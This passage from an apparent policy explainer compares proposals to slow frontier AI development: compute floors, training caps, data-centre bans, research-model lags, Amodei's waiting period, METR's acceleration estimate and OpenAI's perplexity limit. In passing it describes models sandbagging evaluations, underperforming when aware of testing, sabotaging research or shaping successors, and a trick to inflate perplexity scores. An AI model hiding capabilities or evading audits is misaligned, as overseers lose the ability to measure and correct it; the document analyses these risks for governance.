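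The floor would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if a company spent all of it on capability research, and rise towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to work. AI Futures Project also takes seriously an alternative in which the research stays private. Auditors would then confirm the research's purpose and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights.

For the customer floor, auditors with a privileged employee's access would check that the inference goes to outsiders. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might suffice. Companies do not yet keep accounts that would make an audit easy. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan quotes, describes a single pool of compute that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

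Selling access to a model can still help the seller's research. A partner could buy access, use the model to produce training data or grade its answers to thousands of tasks, and send the results back. The company could also train on its records of customer activity. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on anything they keep from serving customers.

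Efficiency gains are harder to forbid. If engineers halve the compute an experiment needs, the same 5% allows twice as many experiments, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities directly, including those of internal models, and to adjust the floors if progress is too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, but AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models on similar tasks and seeing how much they improve.

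### How long a fixed percentage lasts

AI Futures Project put the floors into its forecasting model. It assumed that they take effect when companies reach an Automated Coder, that capability research gets the remaining 5%, and that published safety research helps capability as much as another 5% would. For everything else, it used the median estimates of two of its forecasters.

It concludes that a constant percentage adds most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability. It argues that adding most of that time late in a takeoff would be better, because haste is more dangerous then and researchers have better AI to help them with alignment.

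The extra time comes early because companies keep adding chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a company's total compute doubles every six months and that research pace at a given capability rises with the square root of research compute. If a rule made a company cut research from 40% of its compute to 5%, an eightfold cut, research would become about 2.8 times slower, since 2.8 is roughly the square root of eight.

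After 18 months the company's compute has doubled three times, to eight times the original amount. Five per cent of the new total equals 40% of the old one, so the company has as much research compute as it had before the cut. The rule still limits research, because without it the company would have eight times as much research compute. But if the aim was to keep research below its original pace, the rule no longer achieves it.

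To hold research compute constant, a regulator would have to halve the permitted share every six months, from 5% to about 0.6% after 18 months. An absolute limit on research compute would avoid these revisions. A percentage limit also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, as Gan acknowledges. Under the 70% and 25% floors, a company has to buy twenty chips to gain one for capability research, but fourteen of the twenty would earn money from customers.

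Both assumptions are uncertain. Gan also tries exponents of 0.3 and 1 instead of the square root's 0.5, which would mean the same eightfold cut slows research by a factor of 1.9 or 8. The 18-month figure depends only on how fast compute grows. Gan calls doubling every six months a fast case because it matches the recent growth of Anthropic's compute spending. Growth could be slower because, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains, new data centres and chip factories take years to build. If compute doubled every year, the company would need three years to make up the cut.

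The next table applies Gan's equations to a whole takeoff. It uses his standard company, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research and would finish the takeoff in 18 months. The full-speed row is his, and the other rows are calculated from the same equations.

| Limit | Months for the first half of the capability gains | Months for the second half | Whole takeoff | Customers' compute at month 18, relative to the start |
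|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 | 18 | 8 times |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety, 5% for capability | 29 | 4 | 33 | 12 times |
| The same floors, if safety work helps capability as much as another 5% would | 24 | 4 | 28 | 12 times |
| All compute for customers in the first 12 months, then the usual shares | 21 | 2 | 23 | 8 times |
| No new chips after the start, usual shares | 24 | 8 | 32 | No growth |

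The floors add 15 months to the takeoff, but only about one of those months falls in the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. If safety research helps capability as much as AI Futures Project assumes, the delay shrinks to 10 months. Much of the delay therefore depends on whether publication discourages companies from using their safety compute for capability research.

A twelve-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only five months. The company resumes with four times as many chips as it had when it stopped, and passes through the dangerous second half faster than it would have without a pause. This is the compute overhang that critics of the 2023 pause letter warned about. Gan finds that a pause at the start could still lower the risk a little, even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would spend less time operating its most dangerous models.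 This finding assumes that each step of progress is no more dangerous when it happens faster, which people who worry about overhang doubt.

Gan also estimates how floors would change the probability of catastrophe, using a research share of 7.7%, which delays the takeoff by exactly a year. In ten versions of how safety research might work, the floors lower that probability by 15 to 71 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by about five points, because the company spends more months operating each dangerous model.

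Early delay has some advantages besides leaving rivals less to copy or steal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that slowing development late can increase worldwide risk if a foreign rival keeps racing and catches up at high capability.

### Whether customers or research should give up the compute

Safety research could also get its extra compute from what is used to serve customers. In his paper on safety research, Gan models a regulator who wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but who can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and cannot delay any level of capability by more than a year.

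If customers give up the compute, better models still arrive on time. If the compute comes out of capability research instead, new models arrive later. Safety work then has longer to progress before each one, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff is over.

Gan's main result is that the cheaper source depends on how much compute customers could use at that point. With his standard settings, the extra compute should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's total, and from both customers and research if they could use less.

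In the case he treats as standard, customers can use all the freed compute and may lose service worth about two months of the takeoff. Of the plans that take compute only from customers, the best he found uses it early, giving safety research more than a third of the company's compute at first and 5% by the midpoint. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point, even if customers could use none of the freed compute.

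This seems to count against floors that take nearly everything from capability research, but different assumptions easily change the answer. If a company already puts more than 64% of its compute into research, some should be taken from research no matter how much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes spending on free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. The answer also changes if the pace of research responds only weakly to compute, or if each further loss of service hurts customers much more than the last. A regulator willing to let customers lose about 30% of their service during the takeoff, up from 11.5% in the standard case, would also take compute from research.

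Gan then tests fixed shares that the regulator must choose before knowing how safety research works. In his standard settings, not knowing how productive the research is adds less than a third of a percentage point of risk, but uncertainty about whether it also speeds up capability adds up to about six points. This is consistent with AI Futures Project's worry about research that advances both safety and capability.

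The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and he says he checked all the output. The 75% comes from AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan chose many of the other inputs for illustration. He models one company that obeys the rules, and in most of the paper he assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does. When he drops this assumption, the fixed shares he recommends for the standard case leave a 99% probability of catastrophe. His work is a good guide to which facts a regulator would need, but the percentages depend too heavily on his assumptions to write into a law.

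### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute limits how many calculations may go into training any one model. Regulators count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The 2023 pause letter had a similar aim but did not specify a number. Some proposals for an international treaty would set a numerical cap.

A cap would stop the largest training runs, which are also the hardest to hide. Smaller-scale research could continue, as it did when Anthropic postponed its pretraining run. Companies could also improve their methods and let finished models use more compute on each problem. Customers would keep all their current service and might get some of the chips that the large runs would have used, but they would miss out on any better models those runs would have produced.

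Caps appeal to people who think new dangers come mainly from scale and to people who want to leave small developers alone, though a fixed cap would soon affect small developers too. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.

An older report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips, which let more developers reach the cap. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let all developers get more capability without exceeding the cap. To keep capability constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and would then be regulating smaller and smaller developers.

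A limit also needs a definition of what counts towards the total. Otherwise, a company might stay under it by splitting a run into stages, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay in favour of controls on compute, propose counting the computations on which a model's output depends. The small model's total would then include some of the compute used to train the large one. This would close the loophole, but auditors would need reliable records of where all the training data came from.

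### Bans on new data centres

Some American politicians would go further and limit the supply of compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) links to that announcement as an example of the crude measures that IFP wants to avoid.

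People can support a ban for very different reasons. Residents may object to the electricity and water that a data centre uses. Workers may fear that AI will replace them, and so want slower adoption. Someone who fears losing control of AI would support a ban because it would leave fewer chips for training and research, and would see slower adoption as a drawback.

In theory, stopping the growth of compute would put more of the delay in the period when AI is most dangerous than the percentage floors would. In the table, it lengthens the takeoff by about as much as the floors do, but the second half takes eight months instead of four. The drawback is that customers get no additional compute. By month 18, they would have an eighth of the compute they would have had at full speed, and less than a tenth of what the floors would give them.

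A real ban would probably slow research less than this. Chips in existing data centres would keep working, and companies could replace them with faster ones or build abroad. The calculation also assumes that companies keep dividing their compute as before, but a company short of chips might take them from customers to protect its research. The ban could then affect hospitals and small businesses before it affected the company's researchers. If the company cut the customers' share from 45% to 20% and moved the difference to research, its research would go about 20% faster on the same chips, while customers would lose more than half their service.

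Fist and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States and get enough electricity for them. IFP proposes moving chips from automated research to other uses once that research becomes too dangerous. For anyone mainly concerned about automated research, this is better than never building the chips, provided that someone can check where they go.

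A slower build-out would at least keep a percentage limit on research compute effective for longer. If total compute doubled every two years, the company that cut its research share from 40% to 5% would need six years, instead of 18 months, to return to its original amount of research compute.

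## What would limits on using AI for AI research slow?

Limits on computing power reduce the number of experiments a company can run. Other proposals instead restrict which AI models its researchers may use in their work. The company could still train a model of any size and sell it to anyone, but its researchers would have to use an older model or, in the strictest version, none.

These proposals would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. One worry is that each model may shorten the wait for a better one, until nobody has time to examine a model before its successor arrives. The other is that a model that writes training code, picks training data and grades the results has many chances to shape its successor, possibly in ways nobody wants. Anthropic writes that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, securing and monitoring them will matter much more.

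Many people would slow the loop and leave products alone, because a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records adds very little to either danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any measure to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A limit on AI's role in research fits both conditions better than a cut in chip supply does, though IFP would not limit anything until research crosses a risk threshold.

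### The research-model lag

The third option on AI Futures Project's list is a research-model lag. Companies could use a model to do or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project calls nine months its best guess.

Limits on using AI for AI research could let customers use a new model before the company's own researchers do. At present, staff usually get it first. If a model finished training in January, for example, customers might get it in February, once the company had tested it, but the company's researchers would have to wait until October. AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond, because outsiders would learn what a model can do before it starts speeding up research.

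The lag would also delay when AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. By October, evaluators would have had nine months to find out whether the January model deceives or cheats. If the rule exempted monitoring, as AI Futures Project would prefer, a newer model could monitor the older one's work.

One variant, a freeze, bars models above a fixed capability level from being used in research. It becomes stricter over time as the gap between the best permitted model and the best existing one grows. AI Futures Project thinks a single country could maintain a freeze only if the level were fairly high. Another variant, a "uniform" lag, would delay new models' release to customers as well as their use in research. This would stop outside partners from using a company's newest model to do research for it, but the lag would lose most of its appeal to people who want to leave products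 alone.

### Why the lag matters more in a fast takeoff

The faster models improve, the more a rule limiting researchers to nine-month-old models slows research. If the newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the older one makes it 1.4 times as fast, the rule slows research by about 7%. If the newest model makes research 10 times as fast and the older one makes it twice as fast, the rule slows it by 80%.

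The table shows how this adds up for a company that has always used its newest model and starts obeying the rule today. The company wants to make as much progress as three years of work would bring at today's pace. Research speed doubles with every year's worth of progress in the fast case and every four years' worth in the slow case. The results follow from these assumptions alone and are not a forecast.

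| | Months for the first half of the progress | Months for the second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast case, no lag | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Fast case, nine-month lag | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Slow case, no lag | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Slow case, nine-month lag | 18 | 14 | 32 |

The lag adds about a year in the fast case and about four months in the slow one. By the end of the fast case, the newest model could make research eight times as fast as it is today, but the researchers are using an older one that makes it less than three times as fast.

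Sceptics who accepted the rule would therefore give up four months in 28, which is not nothing, but they would keep every product.

### The lag compared with limits on compute

In the fast case, the lag more than doubles the length of the second half of a takeoff. By Gan's equations, the floors for customers and safety research lengthen that half only from three months to four. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, but in AI Futures Project's own modelling, too, the lag allows faster progress than the floors do at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. Even so, AI Futures Project's complaint that too much of the extra time from the floors comes early also applies to the lag.

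A company also cannot get around the lag just by buying more chips, as it can with a fixed percentage. More chips would let it run more copies of the old model but would not make that model smarter.

A cut in research compute slows a company from the first day, even if its models can't do useful research. A deployment lag does little until the models are good at research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a co-author conclude that caps on research compute are about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, for the immediate effect of the cap and the lasting effect of the lag. They think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible, and they say they may well change their minds.

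### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed a much shorter wait on 30 November 2026, in the second of his pacing essays. The wait is one of five principles for a law on frontier AI, and he calls it a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The passage, reprinted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, models make the arithmetic on a company's chips more efficient or write code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, in which no human intervenes or understands what is happening. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that any company that did it would be acting dangerously. He offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line in between.

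Anthropic says it will adopt a 14-day version now, as an experiment. The next table sets both beside AI Futures Project's lag.

| | AI Futures Project's lag | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | Perhaps nine months | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Models covered | All | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier |
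| What they may not do | Conduct or assist AI research | Enhance the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Who could lengthen it | The government | A qualified agency, and by a lot | Anthropic |
| Who would check | Auditors who can see what models are doing | Embedded evaluators, as part of checking a company's risk controls | Anthropic, which has begun to work with embedded evaluators |

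Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that Anthropic's staff can use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

The evaluators are the weakest part of the checking. Amodei wants them to have roughly the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully provided it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Evaluators need to see which model wrote a piece of training code to tell whether the company waited.

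The words "significantly greater" could also weaken the law. A company that improved its model slightly every two weeks might never train one that had to wait. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one from 60 days earlier instead of the one just before it.

### How much time the waits would buy

Several people have tried to estimate the effect of these waits, mostly with AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) looks at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough figure for a cap on the share of compute that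 goes to capability research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work | Lifland |
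| 15% cap on capability research | A year's delay to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

A 60-day wait causes a delay of about four months because each late model also delays its successor. The delay is no longer than that because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the best model it already has, which is only slightly behind. Their figures agree with Lifland's, but this is weak support for either, since both come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also says his estimate for the longer wait is generous, because it assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

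Gould and Bostock object that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in his first essay. The objection is fair for the initial wait of 60 to 90 days, but the agency could extend that wait, and Amodei also wants to block models that lack matching safeguards.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, and nothing at all happens during each wait, the total delay is 84 days. He thinks the actual number of generations may be far smaller. He also criticizes Anthropic because it will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

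Lifland views a 14-day wait more favorably, calling its effect "non-negligible" and valuing the practice it would give Anthropic. Even for a short wait, a company has to decide which uses of a model count as research, as it would for a longer one.

### How strong the loop is

A limit on AI's role in research makes sense only if AI is speeding up research, or soon will. Until the autumn of 2026, most of the evidence for this came from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reported its own figures for how much code Claude writes and how often Claude's choices beat a researcher's.

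METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside check so far, estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and saw figures on training, staffing and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

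METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for extra progress equal to 80% of the old pace, and other factors would account for extra progress equal to 20%.

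These figures depend on the method of calculation and on whether unreleased models are included. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure partly by adding unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. This may partly explain why Epoch AI, in August, found no recent speedup.

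METR lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. However, the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

The most dramatic and least reliable estimate comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a twelvefold gain in each employee's productivity does not speed up the company twelvefold.

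Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR's published report describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that so much redaction makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of data that METR itself says is open to several interpretations.

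So far, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its view of the obstacles several times during the assessment.

Companies also set their own thresholds for this danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further and concludes from her reading of the report that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

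In a runaway loop, each round of improvement would speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. A year of data from one company cannot settle whether that is happening, even with a doubling. The evidence does mean that a lag would slow research more than sceptics may have assumed. Suppose that AI's contribution at Anthropic grew steadily from nothing to 80% of the old pace over twelve months, and that it depends only on which model the staff use. A nine-month-old model would then contribute 20%, and a nine-month lag would slow the company's progress by about 30% today.

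### What counts as AI research

Any of these rules needs someone to decide whether a model is doing AI research. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more pressing to say what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. AI Futures Project expects that auditors could learn to tell by looking at what a model does, with some trial and error. Some cases are easy. If an engineer asks a new model to fix the company's billing software, that is not AI research, and if she asks it to design the next training run, it is. Many others are harder:

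- The new model finds security holes in the computers that the company uses for training. Anthropic would allow this as security work, but the repairs may also make training runs more reliable.
- It grades another model's answers, and the company trains on the grades. Nobody asked it to do research, yet its judgement goes straight into the next model.
- It makes the company's chips run existing models more cheaply. Customers benefit, but so does every experiment that uses the same chips.
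- It helps a safety team to find out why a model cheats. The team's discovery may also show how to make models more capable.
- It teaches a small, cheap model for customers. The small model is not at the frontier, but the method may work on a larger one.
- It summarises new scientific papers for a researcher, who then has an idea for an experiment.
- An old model gets a small update. If the update restarts the clock, companies may leave known faults unrepaired. If it does not, a company could turn an old model into a new one by many small updates.

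AI Futures Project's wording would forbid most of these because it covers any assistance with AI research. Amodei's applies only if the work enhances the capabilities of a future frontier model, so an auditor would have to predict the work's effects or judge its purpose. The broader rule is easier to apply but would hamper more work that is harmless.

Exemptions raise the same difficulty. AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Another option is to allow safety research only on designated compute and require companies to publish all results from it. Having to publish would discourage misuse, as it would under the safety floor.

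Records of how a company uses its chips could help verify lags. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job. Their sample entries list each job's type, user, model, data and chip-hours. They designed the log to verify limits on compute but think it could verify lags too. If an entry showed an engineer on the pretraining team using a three-week-old model, the auditor could ask why.

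Dean and Larsen argue that simple logs would be unreliable if a company were determined to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. An error of that size matters little to a cap on compute, because it allows only a little extra research. It may matter more to a lag, because a project could get the one idea it needs from a few unrecorded hours with the newest model.

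## Can the limit be set on capability or risk instead?

A compute floor or a research-model lag treats two companies alike if they devote the same share of their chips to research and wait equally long before using their newest models, though they may pose very different dangers. One company may monitor its models closely and withdraw any that misbehave, while the other may have found an algorithm that gets a far more capable model out of the same chips. AI Futures Project likes such limits because auditors can check them, but sees them all as proxies for the risk it wants to reduce.

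A regulator could target that risk more directly by limiting how capable a model may be, or could try to limit the risk itself. But capability is harder to measure than chips, and risk is much harder still.

### Caps on capability

A regulator needs a way to measure capability before it can cap it, and AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the ECI from results on many benchmarks, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that Epoch AI estimates the frontier's growth at 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a cap five points above today's best model would begin to affect companies in three or four months. If the government then raised the cap by about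 eight points a year, capability would grow half as fast as it does now.

Better algorithms would not help a company get around a cap on capability, as they can with a limit on compute. But developers often find out what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. A company could therefore exceed the cap by accident, and the regulator would have to decide what to do about a model that already exists. Testing the model during training would give some warning.

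A combined score can also miss a dangerous skill, since a model with an unremarkable total may still be exceptionally good at designing viruses. AI Futures Project would consider an index that focuses on risky capabilities, such as automating AI research.

Under a cap on benchmark scores, companies would want low scores and might train their models to fail the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project would include some private benchmarks so that companies cannot prepare for them. As with compute floors, it would also have auditors train the model further to check for hidden skills. A model that lacks a skill usually needs a lot of training to acquire it, but a little training may bring back a skill that the model has only been taught to hide. Auditors could also use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs that someone had trained the model to underperform.

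Auditors would find nothing in the records, however, if a model underperformed without anyone having trained it to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Further training might still reveal the underperformance, but auditors should not rely on the model's first score.

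An older scheme based the limit on a set of dangerous abilities instead of one score. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed "coordinated pausing". Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and notify the other developers, who would pause theirs too. They would resume only after studying the danger and putting adequate safeguards in place. This ties the limit more closely to actual harm than an index does, but it works only for dangers that someone thought to test for.

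### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose two principles. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The second principle, like coordinated pausing, makes progress depend on safeguards. The first principle goes further because it could hold back even a perfectly aligned model that had passed every safety test.

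The first threshold concerns monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki cites a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the milestone developers should reach first.

Altman and Brockman say very little about enforcement. They want companies to apply the standards consistently, but accept that interpreting them will take some judgement. They don't say where the first threshold should be, who would measure a model against it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people. Downes (2026), a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there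 are no limits. That describes the text fairly, since no company could yet breach it. But the proposal does give other companies a criterion and a measure to argue about, and OpenAI has published its own results on that measure.

### Perplexity as the measure

The measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use alongside other evaluations. Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well they do this, and lower scores are better. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on text it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is *e* raised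 to that power. If a model gives the right token a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens, and its log-perplexity is about 1.39.

Pachocki (2026) made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before the Altman and Brockman post. He argues that modern AI gets its intelligence from training a very large predictor on a very large amount of data, and that most other techniques only harness the result. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured these scores on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training.

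The next table pairs the scores reported in Free Press Journal with the abilities that OpenAI noticed. The middle column, calculated from the scores assuming natural logarithms, shows the probability that would produce each score if the model assigned it to every correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
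| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Nothing yet; Pachocki expects new abilities here but does not know which |

Small improvements in prediction have thus come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki admits that OpenAI did not know. This uncertainty makes perplexity a poor guide to where a limit should be, but it is also the best argument for having one. OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so a scheme that takes effect only after a failed test could miss them. A limit at 0.70 would apply whatever those abilities turned out to be. Pachocki has not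 proposed this or any other number, and PYMNTS reports that he set no date.

He does think the matter is urgent. He expects AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that AI's help with monitoring will keep up.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Mint's *Explained* gives four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges:

- Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
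- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements will bring larger jumps in intelligence.

The omission of later training weakens a limit the most. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but differ little in OpenAI's scores. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. A limit a little below GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through nearly everything else OpenAI achieved in those years, including its reasoning models. The scores began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so a limit would affect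 OpenAI more today.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's ECI score from its release date and its perplexity before the later training. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress did not need better perplexity (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

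Ivanov is unsure whether this is true of them. Under a limit, companies would put much more effort into the kinds of progress it still allowed. On the other hand, some developers of open-weight models improve by distilling stronger closed ones, which frontier companies can't do. He adds that halving the pace would be better than nothing and might be the right amount.

Comparing companies looks like a smaller problem. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI thinks different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Hindustan Times found no published figures from OpenAI's rivals. But Ivanov ran all his models on the same text, written after they had finished training, and corrected for the different ways they divide it into tokens. Using code, web pages or other material made little difference. An auditor with access to the companies' models could probably do the same.

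A company could also make its score worse on purpose. As Ivanov points out, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to any text with a Z in it. An auditor would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones. A little further training on ordinary text might reveal some of them, as it might with sandbagging.

Despite these problems, several people who want pacing welcomed the idea. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. A colleague of hers, who posts as Tenobrus, was unsure it was the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from companies using their chips more efficiently. Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on perplexity would capture those gains.

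### Limiting the risk itself

A very capable model under good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that nobody is monitoring. The last and most ambitious of AI Futures Project's four options would therefore limit how much risk each company may create. For example, the government might require each company to keep the existential risk from its AI below 1% a month.

Companies would have to justify their plans with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs already write them. Several outside organisations, given the same access to a company's systems as an employee, would then each estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe during a given future period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights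 for every company, and compare it with the limit.

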